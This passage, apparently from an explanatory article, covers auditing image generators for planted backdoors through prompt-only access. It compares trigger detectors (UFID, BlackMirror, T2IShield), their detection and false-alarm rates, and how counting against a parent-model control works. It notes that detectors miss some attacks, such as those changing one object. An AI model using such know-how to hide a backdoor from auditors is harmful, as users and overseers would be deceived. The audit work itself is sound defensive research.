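Much of that strength comes from the control. If the auditor had generated only 300 pictures with the parent model, that model's rate could be as high as 1%. The factor for a 10.5% rate would then drop to about 76, and the odds would be roughly 3 to 4.

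Finding no logos in 30 pictures cuts the odds that the generator inserts them in 10.5% of pictures to about 4% of their previous value, but it doesn't change the odds that the generator has a planted response whose trigger was not in the prompts.

### When the auditor can only send prompts

Most leading image generators in 2026 run on their developers' servers, so an outside auditor can send prompts and look at the results but cannot inspect the model's internals. The auditor therefore cannot compute densities, invert photographs, search embeddings, read internal features or run NDDL.

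Counting still works, and so does CompCon, since both need only prompts and pictures. The criterion that best fits the auditor's decision is therefore also the one that works without access to the model itself. Finding a good control is difficult because the parent model is usually secret, and a rival company's generator differs in too many ways to be more than a rough guide. Services may also rewrite prompts, filter pictures or change versions during the audit, so the resulting rate describes the service and may not hold for the model inside it.

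Detecting triggers from the prompt alone has improved, but it is still much weaker than counting appearances of a known logo. An earlier method, UFID, changes the prompt slightly and flags it if the pictures stay very similar. This works well for attacks that always return the same picture, but badly for attacks that change only one object. In the test by Li, Liu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3.5, UFID was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

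*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares individual objects instead. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. Any extra or missing object is suspicious. The method then removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures, and checks whether the discrepancy persists. A planted object should keep appearing, while a tree that the generator happened to add should usually disappear.

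BlackMirror needs the repeat check because nearly every picture contains something the prompt did not mention. Without the check, it wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts. With it, false alarms fell to 15.1%, and the method caught 95.4% of triggered prompts, averaged over eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5. UFID caught 79.6% with 48.8% false alarms. An alarm from BlackMirror therefore multiplies the odds that a prompt contains a trigger by about 6, compared with 1.6 for UFID.

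Some false alarms, such as those caused by Apple logos on laptops, may persist regardless of the number of repeats. Running the same prompts on other generators would identify tendencies that many of them share.

Access to the weights does not guarantee a better detector, and published detection rates may not hold in a new test. T2IShield, which reads the model's attention maps, classified between 73% and 86% of prompts correctly in tests by Li, Liu and colleagues. In the *BlackMirror* tests, it caught 43.2% of triggered prompts but also flagged 45.3% of harmless ones, so its alarms did not help identify triggered prompts. Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their prompts and triggers differed. Before relying on a detector, an auditor should plant a few harmless triggers in copies of a similar open model and test the detector on those copies.

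A company could make a prompt-only audit much stronger without releasing its weights. It could keep the model version and settings fixed, turn off prompt rewriting and filters for the auditor, and give the auditor the same access to the model from before the last round of fine-tuning. The auditor could then compare how often the logo appears in each model's images, using the earlier model as a control. To look for triggers, the company could run a detector on its users' requests and give the auditor the flagged prompts. The auditor could then test each prompt with and without the suspicious words.
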